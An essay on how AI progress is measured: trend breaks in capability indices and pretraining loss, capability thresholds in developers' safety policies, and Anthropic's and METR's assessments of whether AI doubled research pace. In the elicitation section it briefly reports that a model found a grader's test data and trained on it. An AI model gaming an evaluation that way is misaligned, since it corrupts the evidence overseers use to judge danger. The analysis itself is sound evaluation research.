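Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the fullest analysis. It examines four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

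The researchers fitted eight kinds of trend to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. They compared the trends by fitting each one to the early data and checking how well it predicted the next six months. They then added one more data point and repeated the test. A trend that fits past data only because its curve is flexible does badly on this test.

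They also prepared the data in four ways. In one, they drew a line between successive record-holders and sampled it daily, so that a burst of small releases wouldn't be mistaken for faster progress. This addresses the problem of release schedules, but not of changing benchmarks.

On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact rate of growth.

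A time horizon that doubles at a steady rate accelerates when measured in hours. The researchers took logarithms before they fitted the trends, so their result is stronger than an acceleration in hours and means that the doubling itself became faster.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's rules could be the reason. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated their training on that kind of work. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration might not show up.

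Epoch AI cautions that the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) easy to apply. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

The size and date of the break are less certain than its existence. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, estimated a 90% acceleration for the ECI, with the break in April 2024, and a 40% acceleration for time horizons, with the break in October 2024.

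### Did the benchmarks change instead?

Lewis offers an alternative explanation for the apparent acceleration in 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a wave of new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills those models are best at. If the tests shifted towards the new models' strengths, the models would seem to be a sudden advance.

As evidence, he compares the discrimination of old and new benchmarks. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards discriminate about 1.5 times as strongly as earlier ones, or about twice as strongly without the small penalty that Epoch AI's fitting procedure puts on extreme values. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with low discrimination, so its results involve no switch between tests that could create an acceleration.

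METR's tasks have a similar join between two sets. The easiest quarter are very short software actions, and most of the rest come from a separate set of longer tasks. Progress sped up at about the point where models had mastered the short ones. A long task resembles a chain of short actions, so a small gain in reliability on each action adds up to a larger gain on the whole task. Steady improvement would therefore appear to speed up at the join. The ECI and the time horizon might then both show an acceleration because they share this flaw.

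Lewis acknowledges that this is not proof. His data would look the same if the benchmarks really had become more discriminating and the ECI had corrected for it properly. They would also look the same if old benchmarks have low discrimination only because most of the models tested on them score near the ceiling. He chose the 2024 cut-off without a formal method, looked up some release dates himself, and did not recalculate the index on older or newer benchmarks alone.

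The first of those caveats is serious for the ECI. The index divides each log-odds gain by the benchmark's slope, so a steeper benchmark doesn't automatically produce a larger gain in capability. For Lewis's explanation to hold, the new benchmarks must also measure a different mix of skills. The join between METR's two sets of tasks is a more direct problem, because METR fits a single slope to both.

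In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running notes, nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no acceleration until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled, as far as the sparse data can show.

If the ECI were simply stretched above a certain score, every company's models should seem to speed up on passing that score. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's models went from 137 to 147 between September 2024 and April 2025. Anthropic's went from 134 to 147 between October 2024 and September 2025, before the break in their own trend, which counts against a stretched scale. It doesn't rule out a shift in the mix of skills, since that would favour the first company to train its models heavily on reasoning, which was OpenAI.

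The slopes are 6 and 14 points a year, so rescaling could still remove the 2024 acceleration, but only if a point on the upper part of the index represented less than half as much capability as a point on the lower part. Lewis shows that nobody can rule this out, but nobody has given a reason to believe it. A faster pace on three measures is reasonable evidence that progress in maths and coding sped up, but much weaker evidence about AI in general.

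### The faster fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published pretraining loss, a measure that has no ceiling of 100% and no answer key. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss is better.

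Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposes the measure as a shared basis for comparing developers' models and setting safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the figures: a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

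To see how much of this depends on the scale, suppose loss starts at 0.95, falls at the slower rate for three years and then at the faster rate for nine months. It would reach 0.884 at the break and 0.767 at the end.

| Scale | Yearly improvement before | Yearly improvement after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.022 | 0.156 | 7.1 |
| Perplexity (e to the power of the loss) | 0.055 | 0.356 | 6.5 |
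| Typical probability of the right token | 0.9 points | 6.8 points | 7.8 |
| Logarithm of the loss above an assumed floor of 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 9.2 |

The last row accounts for text that is impossible to predict, which gives loss a floor just as accuracy has a ceiling. Nobody knows where the floor is for OpenAI's data, and a higher one would raise the ratio further. Still, progress accelerates on all four scales. How analysts fit the trend matters at least as much as the scale. Estimates of the ratio range from 4 to 10 depending on the fit, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

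The data have weaknesses that a change of scale can't fix. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for that. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, the average loss per token rises from 0.91 to 1.01 even if the model predicts the code equally well. This could hide real progress before 2026 and exaggerate the break. Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

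A break can also be real without research having sped up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and it should flatten again. Anthropic's loss curve fits this account fairly well. Techkoll reports that METR sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026 too, but that the change is less distinct, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

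### When two measures disagree about the date

The ECI has a break in 2024 and, according to METR's researchers, none in early 2026. The opposite is true of OpenAI's loss. Changing the scale can't reconcile the two measures, because they rank the models differently. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the clearest example, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

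Most of that difference comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this later stage. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates how much improvement pretraining loss misses. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores still rise about half as fast as the best open-weight score (52%, range 35% to 75%).

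Techkoll reports another possible explanation from METR's researchers: models may also differ in how well they use extra tokens when writing an answer. This skill raises benchmark scores without affecting pretraining loss.

On any reasonable scale for loss, the evidence therefore strongly supports the claim that OpenAI's models began improving much faster at predicting code in 2026, but it doesn't support the claim that AI capability began to improve seven times as fast that year.

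### Testing a claim of acceleration

1. Collect at least three dated scores from the same version of the test, run with the same settings. Divide each gain by the number of months it took. If the move from 80% to 90% took a year and the move from 90% to 95% took four months, progress accelerated even in percentage points.
2. Work out the pace as points, as cuts in errors and as log-odds, using the lowest and highest plausible ceilings. Add the chain length or time horizon if the claim is about long tasks, in doublings as well as in steps or hours.
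3. If the scales disagree about whether progress sped up, name the scale in the claim and give the practical reason for using it. If they agree, report the range of ratios.
4. Calculate the uncertainty in the change of pace, not just in each score.
5. Refit the trend without the newest model, with a different starting date, and with a single jump in place of a steeper slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models in several such ways and found that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the data quite well.
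6. Check whether the test changed when the pace did. Where possible, recalculate both periods on the same items, and see whether different companies' models speed up on the same date or at the same score.
7. Look for the break in a measure of a different kind. If it is missing there, limit the claim to the skill that the first measure tests.

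## Setting and reading capability thresholds in safety policies

A capability threshold pairs a description of a dangerous ability with the safeguards a developer plans to have in place once a model has it. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is AI that can significantly help people with a basic science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. Nobody can test for that directly, so developers rely on benchmarks and trials as stand-ins. Someone then has to judge from the score whether the model has the ability.

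### What a failed test rules out

Developers have mostly used these tests to rule out a dangerous ability. They choose a task that any model with the ability should be able to do, so a model that fails probably lacks it, though passing doesn't show that a model has it.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass the test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 5% of the time. If the new model fails, the probability drops from 10% to about 0.6%. Two years later, models have improved so much that 90% of those without the ability also pass. A pass now raises the probability from 10% to only 10.5%. The saturated test no longer gives any reassurance, but it gives almost no evidence of danger either. Converting the score to log-odds doesn't help, because safe and dangerous models get the same result.

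In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic set thresholds in hours of expert work for each of its automated research tasks. On a task that involved speeding up a low-level program, a 200-fold speed-up counted as 8 hours of work and a 300-fold speed-up as 40. Mythos Preview reached 399-fold. It passed the 40-hour threshold on two of the three tasks that had one, and missed it on the third, a compiler task, where it scored 77.2% against a threshold of 90%. Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer provided evidence that the model fell short of the dangerous level, and didn't use them in the decision.

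Even a failure is informative only if the testers elicited the model's best performance. On the same speed-up task, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold, just short of the 8-hour mark. With an experimental scaffold it reached 427-fold, well past the 40-hour mark. High scores can also mislead, because a model can cheat. In one task Mythos Preview found the grader's test data and trained on it, and Anthropic had to exclude those runs.

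For biological weapons, Anthropic relied more on trials with people. It asked biology PhD graduates to use the model to construct catastrophic scenarios, and experts judged their feasibility. No participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings, although experts could consistently construct largely feasible ones. The trial could still rule out some level of capability because participants had plenty of room to do better.

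### Cutoffs, margins and triggers

A fixed cutoff on one benchmark selects the same models on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. So does a rule that sets a separate cutoff for each of several benchmarks.

A safety margin depends on the scale. Developers want to act before a model reaches the dangerous level, because the next model may jump past it. For example, a developer might act once a model is within one typical gain of that level, using the last gain as the estimate of a typical one.

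| Dangerous level | Last gain | Act at, if the gain is in points | Act at, if the gain is in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% to 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 50% to 70% | 70% | 79% |

Log-odds give the earlier warning in the first row and the later one in the second, so neither scale is always more cautious. A margin is in effect a forecast of how much the next model will improve, so the best scale is the one on which past gains have been steadiest. If the record is too short to tell, the developer can use whichever cutoff a model would reach first.

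Triggers for re-testing can fail if they use the wrong scale. Suppose a developer repeats its full safety tests whenever a model gains 5 points on a quick screening test. Once a model scores 96%, no later model can set off the trigger. A rule based on halving the errors would still work near the ceiling, but it would miss a new ability as it emerged, because a rise from 1% to 40% cuts errors only from 99% to 60%. A trigger of 0.7 in log-odds would work in both cases. However, on a 100-question test, a single lucky answer could also set it off by raising the score from 98% to 99%.

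A trigger also depends on which earlier model the new one is compared with. If three models in a row gain 4 points each, none of them sets off a 5-point trigger that compares each model with its predecessor, even though the third is 12 points above the last fully tested model. Anthropic's policy avoids this problem by comparing a new model with all those whose risks the company has publicly analysed. Anthropic must publish a new analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than those, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy gives no number for "significantly", but it also requires a general Risk Report every three to six months, and that schedule doesn't depend on the scale used to report capability.

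### When an average reverses the order

Averages can rank models differently on different scales, so the choice of scale can change which models reach a threshold set on an average. Suppose models X and Y take two tests of skills that an attacker would need. The table gives log-odds in brackets.

| Model | First test | Second test | Mean accuracy | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 99.5% (5.29) | 60% (0.41) | 79.75% | 2.85 |
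| Y | 90% (2.20) | 75% (1.10) | 82.5% | 1.65 |

Only Y would cross a threshold set at a mean accuracy of 80%, while only X would cross one set at a mean log-odds of 2. X leads on log-odds because it misses only one question in 200 on the first test. If it got that question right too, its mean log-odds would be infinite, and it would cross any threshold however badly it did on the second test.

It is better to base a threshold on how the harm would happen than on a preferred scale. Assuming success at one skill is independent of success at the other, an attack that needs both skills succeeds about 60% of the time with X and about 68% with Y, so Y is more dangerous. If either skill is enough, X is more dangerous, because the attack succeeds 99.8% of the time with X and 97.5% with Y. Separate cutoffs for the two tests can handle either case without averaging the scores. The developer acts when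 a model passes both cutoffs in the first case, or either one in the second.

### How Anthropic moved from pass rates to judgement

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set an early warning for autonomous replication at a 50% pass rate on a short list of tasks. The policy also required a "6x scaling buffer" so that tests would give a warning well before further scaling produced a dangerous model.

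The buffer was the first part to fail. According to Anthropic's public log of policy changes (2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It could not make confident predictions of that kind with its techniques, so it had used observation and rough estimates instead. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six after finishing one round three days late.

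In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of its safety policy. The new version calls for arguments that the risks are low and doesn't specify in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

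The research threshold still includes a number, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Version 3.0 described this as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified in April that it meant doubling the pace of progress in overall AI capabilities.

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of scale. On Epoch AI's index, for example, the pace of progress more than doubled when reasoning models arrived, before AI was doing much of the research. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy therefore uses a stricter comparison. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect and twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially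 attributable" to automated research.

The July text defines doubling with an example in which a normal year brings a 3-fold increase in computing power and a 3-fold improvement in algorithms, for a combined gain of 9-fold. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. The factor is squared because progress compounds, so the policy in effect uses a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, going from 1 to 9 is a gain of 8, so doubling the gain would reach only 17.

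Capability has no natural unit, so whether the threshold has been met depends on the scale an analyst uses to project where two years of progress at the old pace would have led.

### Thresholds in other policies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI decides in advance which scores on its automated tests suggest that a model may have reached one of these levels, and experts investigate further when a model gets those scores. One way to reach the Critical level for self-improvement is to produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. Measuring time per generation avoids the need for a capability index, but someone still has to decide how large an improvement counts as a generation.

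Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses similar alert thresholds, which are set low enough to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to re-test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The February 2025 version replaced that number with regular testing, plus tests of any model that might be far more capable than earlier ones.

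Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers are to define measurable tiers of risk and include a safety margin, whose size they choose. The code suggests basing the triggers for lighter tests on factors such as time, computing power or the stage of development. Developers can also do less testing on a model that is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The choice of scale doesn't affect that comparison, but saturation can make it uninformative. If both models score 99%, the new one meets the condition even if it is far more capable.

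In all of these policies, the hardest judgement depends on how developers interpret words such as "significant" or "exceptional". This lets developers use evidence that no benchmark captures. But two developers could also reach different conclusions about the same gain, partly because one reads it in points and the other in log-odds.

### The Claude Mythos Preview decision

By April 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed the research threshold, but its automated tasks could no longer help. Instead, it used its own version of Epoch AI's index, which it fitted to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks.

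Anthropic plotted over time the scores of the models that had set a new company record, and fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint. It then divided the later slope by the earlier one, using each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn as the breakpoint.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
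| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio of 2 in the policy lies between these two results. The larger ratio is fragile because only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, determine the later slope. Anthropic announced them 61 days apart, so a one-point error in the gap between their scores changes the slope by about 6 points a year and the ratio by almost 0.4. Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. A different scale could change the ratio too, as with any such index, but here the choice of breakpoint alone more than doubles it.

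Anthropic treats the slope as another way to rule out danger. If progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have accelerated it, but a speedup could have other causes, so the company would still have to find out why it happened. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that AI had not significantly helped them make those advances. It called this its most direct evidence, and also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were commercially sensitive. External reviewers received more detail, but other readers have to take the claim on trust.

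The slope reflects the work done with earlier models to build Mythos Preview. Any help from Mythos Preview itself would show up only in later models. So by the time the slope confirmed that a model had doubled the pace of research, that model would already have helped build its successors. The July policy partly addresses this delay by covering a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

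In an informal poll, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that progress also depends on computing power for experiments, and that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the staff estimate.

Some staff reported early on that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and that some turned out to be careful execution of a person's plan. The company acknowledged that checking only the positive claims introduced some bias.

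### How much uplift would double the pace?

Critics have mostly challenged the productivity argument, and the policy's example helps explain the disagreement. In that example, normal progress is 9-fold a year, and algorithms contribute 3-fold of it. If computing power keeps growing 3-fold, algorithms have to contribute 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3) to reach 81-fold, so algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast.

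The next step is to convert faster algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in researchers' labour. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra (2026) used a model of this kind in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and estimated a 4-fold to 9-fold increase in labour. She raised her estimate to about 10-fold because new ideas become harder to find as research speeds up.

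Anthropic's 40-fold figure implies that labour matters much less than it would under a square root. In the same simple model, the pace of algorithmic progress would rise with labour to the power of 0.3 instead of 0.5.

| Researcher uplift | Overall pace if the power is 0.3 | Overall pace if the power is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 12-fold | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |

At a 4-fold uplift, the pace stays below double under both assumptions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that a true 4-fold uplift would give about 1.75 times the pace, also below double but much closer to it. Anthropic's conclusion therefore holds at 4-fold, though perhaps by a smaller margin than the company suggested. According to Cotra, staff were informally reporting about 12-fold uplift from internal models by November. At that level, the pace at least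 doubles under one assumption but not under the other.

The staff estimates may be too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a 4-fold uplift to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee work four hours for each hour that passes, in meetings as well as in coding. The article considers that very unlikely. However, Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if the code is of similar quality, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his METR colleagues disagree, and even doubling researchers' output wouldn't double the pace of progress.

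Anthropic gave the most weight to its daily experience of Mythos Preview, which didn't seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Another four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its scaffolding.

In a May review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February Risk Report, which also relied on a staff survey, didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The survey was small, and earlier METR research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also objected that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could replace researchers. Anthropic's April card considers that possibility but calls it unlikely by default.

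Anthropic concluded, with "less confidence than for any prior model", that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. That conclusion was reasonable given the public evidence, but it depended on interviews and impressions that outsiders couldn't check.

### Where later models fell

Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was close to the old trend. Anthropic fitted a line to its models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead, and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, or less than one month ahead. The Opus 4.7 result is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's research, because Mythos Preview had little time to contribute to a model released so soon afterwards. Some readers still saw it as a sign that there had been no speedup. Opus 4.7 also had no effect on the slope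 ratio, which counts only record-setting models.

The estimates then rose towards 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites speed-ups of at least 1.5 times in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card in September and about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model. Adding recent internal models raises the figure to about 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that with the public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. The choice of models can therefore determine whether the trend appears to have changed.

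Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how much can depend on a small difference near a threshold. The company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it was less confident in this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Both "less than 2" and "about 2" accurately describe 1.97, but a reader would draw different conclusions from them.

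In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

METR also looked for evidence that didn't depend on benchmarks. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's data on training compute, headcount and AI use, along with benchmark scores, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

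No capability index can identify the cause of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

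The main publicly available figure therefore still comes from benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models when fitting the index lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests the ratio may drop because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

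Whether this crosses the threshold depends on how one reads the policy. The best estimate, 1.9, is just below 2, but if we treat the interval as describing a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. A developer that acts on its best estimate would not yet treat the threshold as crossed, while one that acts on the upper end of the interval would.

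Whether a threshold is crossed also depends on how much of the speedup must come from AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the April system card, Anthropic asked whether AI by itself had doubled the pace. The July policy requires only that the total pace double and that AI be a substantial part of the reason. With the same 80% share, a total pace of 2.1 would cross the July threshold but not the April one, because AI alone would have raised the pace only to about 1.9.

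Cotra, who took no part in the investigation, thinks the threshold has probably been crossed. She points out that Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If the threshold is crossed, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions.

Anthropic could remove much of this ambiguity by stating in advance which baseline it will use, which models it will count and how likely a doubling has to be before it acts. For an early warning, a 40% chance of having crossed the threshold seems high enough to act on.

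## How the choice of scale shapes public perception

Company staff and outside reviewers can ask for the data behind a reported gain. Most people see only a headline or a chart, so their opinion of a new model may depend on the scale used. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by showing people the same AI gain on different scales and comparing their reactions.

The closest studies didn't vary the scale. In *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (2025), 1,515 people rated how accurate and impressive an AI model was after seeing its answers, not its scores. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject changed their minds more. The audience had chosen to attend,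 so the result may not hold for other people, and the study didn't compare ways of presenting the same numbers.

The experiments described below come from medicine, ecology, the COVID-19 pandemic and research on charts. Applying them to AI is an inference.

### "Errors halved" and "one point better"

Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 2% to 1%. Doctors can call this a relative risk reduction of 50%, an absolute reduction of one percentage point, or one life saved for every 100 patients treated. If an AI model's error rate on a benchmark falls from 2% to 1%, the gain can likewise be reported as "errors halved", "one point better" or "one more right answer per 100 tasks".

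*Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 35 studies. People understood relative and absolute risk reductions about equally well, but found the relative ones more persuasive, by 0.66 standard deviations. A typical person who saw the relative figure was therefore more persuaded than about three quarters of those who saw the absolute one. People also thought the benefit was larger when they saw the relative figure, by 0.41 standard deviations.

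In *The framing effect of relative and absolute risk*, Malenka, Baron and colleagues (1993) asked 470 patients to choose between two equally effective drugs, one described in relative terms and the other in absolute terms. About 57% chose the first and 15% chose the second.

The choice of scale can also affect what people do outside surveys. In 1995, British officials warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. In absolute terms, the risk rose from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, 2007) links the resulting panic to an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

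"Errors halved" will therefore probably impress readers more than "one point better", but that doesn't make it misleading. For some users the ratio is more useful, as long as the report also gives both scores.

### A flat year on ImageNet

*AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (Stanford HAI, April 2023) describes the opposite problem, a gain that looks negligible. It is an interview with Vanessa Parli, a member of the steering committee for Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The best score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points in 2022. Parli said that most of the benchmarks showed minimal progress, and that the team had left some out of its report for that reason.

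"Minimal progress on ImageNet" was a fair reading of this gain, which is small on any scale. The error rate fell from 9.0% to 8.9%, a relative reduction of about 1%, and the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 0.01. Even if faulty labels had limited the attainable score to 94%, avoidable errors would have fallen by only 3%.

ChatGPT came out in the same year that ImageNet scores stood still, so it would be a mistake to conclude from those scores that AI as a whole had stalled. Parli's more careful conclusion was that researchers needed newer and broader benchmarks. She also pointed out that tools with high scores still gave wrong answers in use.

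### Why GPT-5 felt like a small step

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, *New Scientist* ran the headline "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down". *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) quoted the computer scientist David Bader, who also thought improvements were slowing and "not as dramatic as those first couple of releases".

According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, the *New Scientist* reporter, Alex Wilkins, named two benchmarks when asked which he had in mind. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, scores rose from 44% for GPT-3 to 86% for GPT-4, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%.

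Faulty questions limit the attainable score on MMLU to about 93.5%, so no successor to GPT-4 could have gained more than 7.5 points, let alone repeated a 42-point jump. HumanEval had more room for improvement, and whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 made the larger gain there depends on the scale. The table compares HumanEval with METR's time horizon and an early version of Epoch AI's index.

| Measure | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Larger step |
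|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, points gained | 67 | 26 | GPT-4 |
| HumanEval, cut in errors | 67% | 80% | GPT-5 |
| Early Epoch AI index, units gained | 0.61 | 0.99 | GPT-5 |
| Time horizon, minutes gained | 5 | 132 | GPT-5 |
| Time horizon, times longer | 33 | 27 | GPT-4 |

On a log-odds scale, GPT-4's gain over GPT-3 on HumanEval is infinite, because GPT-3 solved none of the problems. Someone defending either headline could choose a scale on which these results support it.

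*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the source of the index figures, describes them as surprising. Under its method, the step to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step to GPT-4, but many people were less impressed by GPT-5. The paper offers two explanations. The first is that OpenAI had released several notable models in between, so users saw the improvement in stages. The second is that the estimates for early models are unreliable because they are based on little data.

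The small gain from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 supports the first explanation. o3 scored 2.48 on that index and GPT-5 scored 2.61, so someone who switched from o3 saw only about an eighth of the gain since GPT-4. Someone who had used only GPT-4o, which scored 1.76, saw most of it. Obsolete adds that people compared GPT-5 with rivals released in the previous few months, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology.

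The index may also understate the earlier step, because it represents GPT-3 by text-davinci-001, a 2021 version that could already follow instructions. The original GPT-3 from 2020 barely could, and that ability was much of what made ChatGPT feel new.

"Twice as large" depends on the index's assumed curve. That curve and users' impressions can't be used to check each other. No one has tested whether people find equal steps on the index equally "impressive", as Epoch AI says they should in theory.

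Epoch AI also tried to capture "perceived progress" by measuring each model on the benchmarks that were prominent when it came out. It found dramatic improvements for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. Using benchmarks from each model's time avoids the ceiling, but the two gains come from different tests, so their sizes can't be compared.

The impression that AI progress had stalled reached Washington within days of GPT-5's launch. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, was struck by how widely people there had accepted that the model was a failure. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete connects this mood with Trump's decision soon afterwards to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, but the timing alone doesn't show that the mood caused the decision.

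### How people read logarithmic graphs

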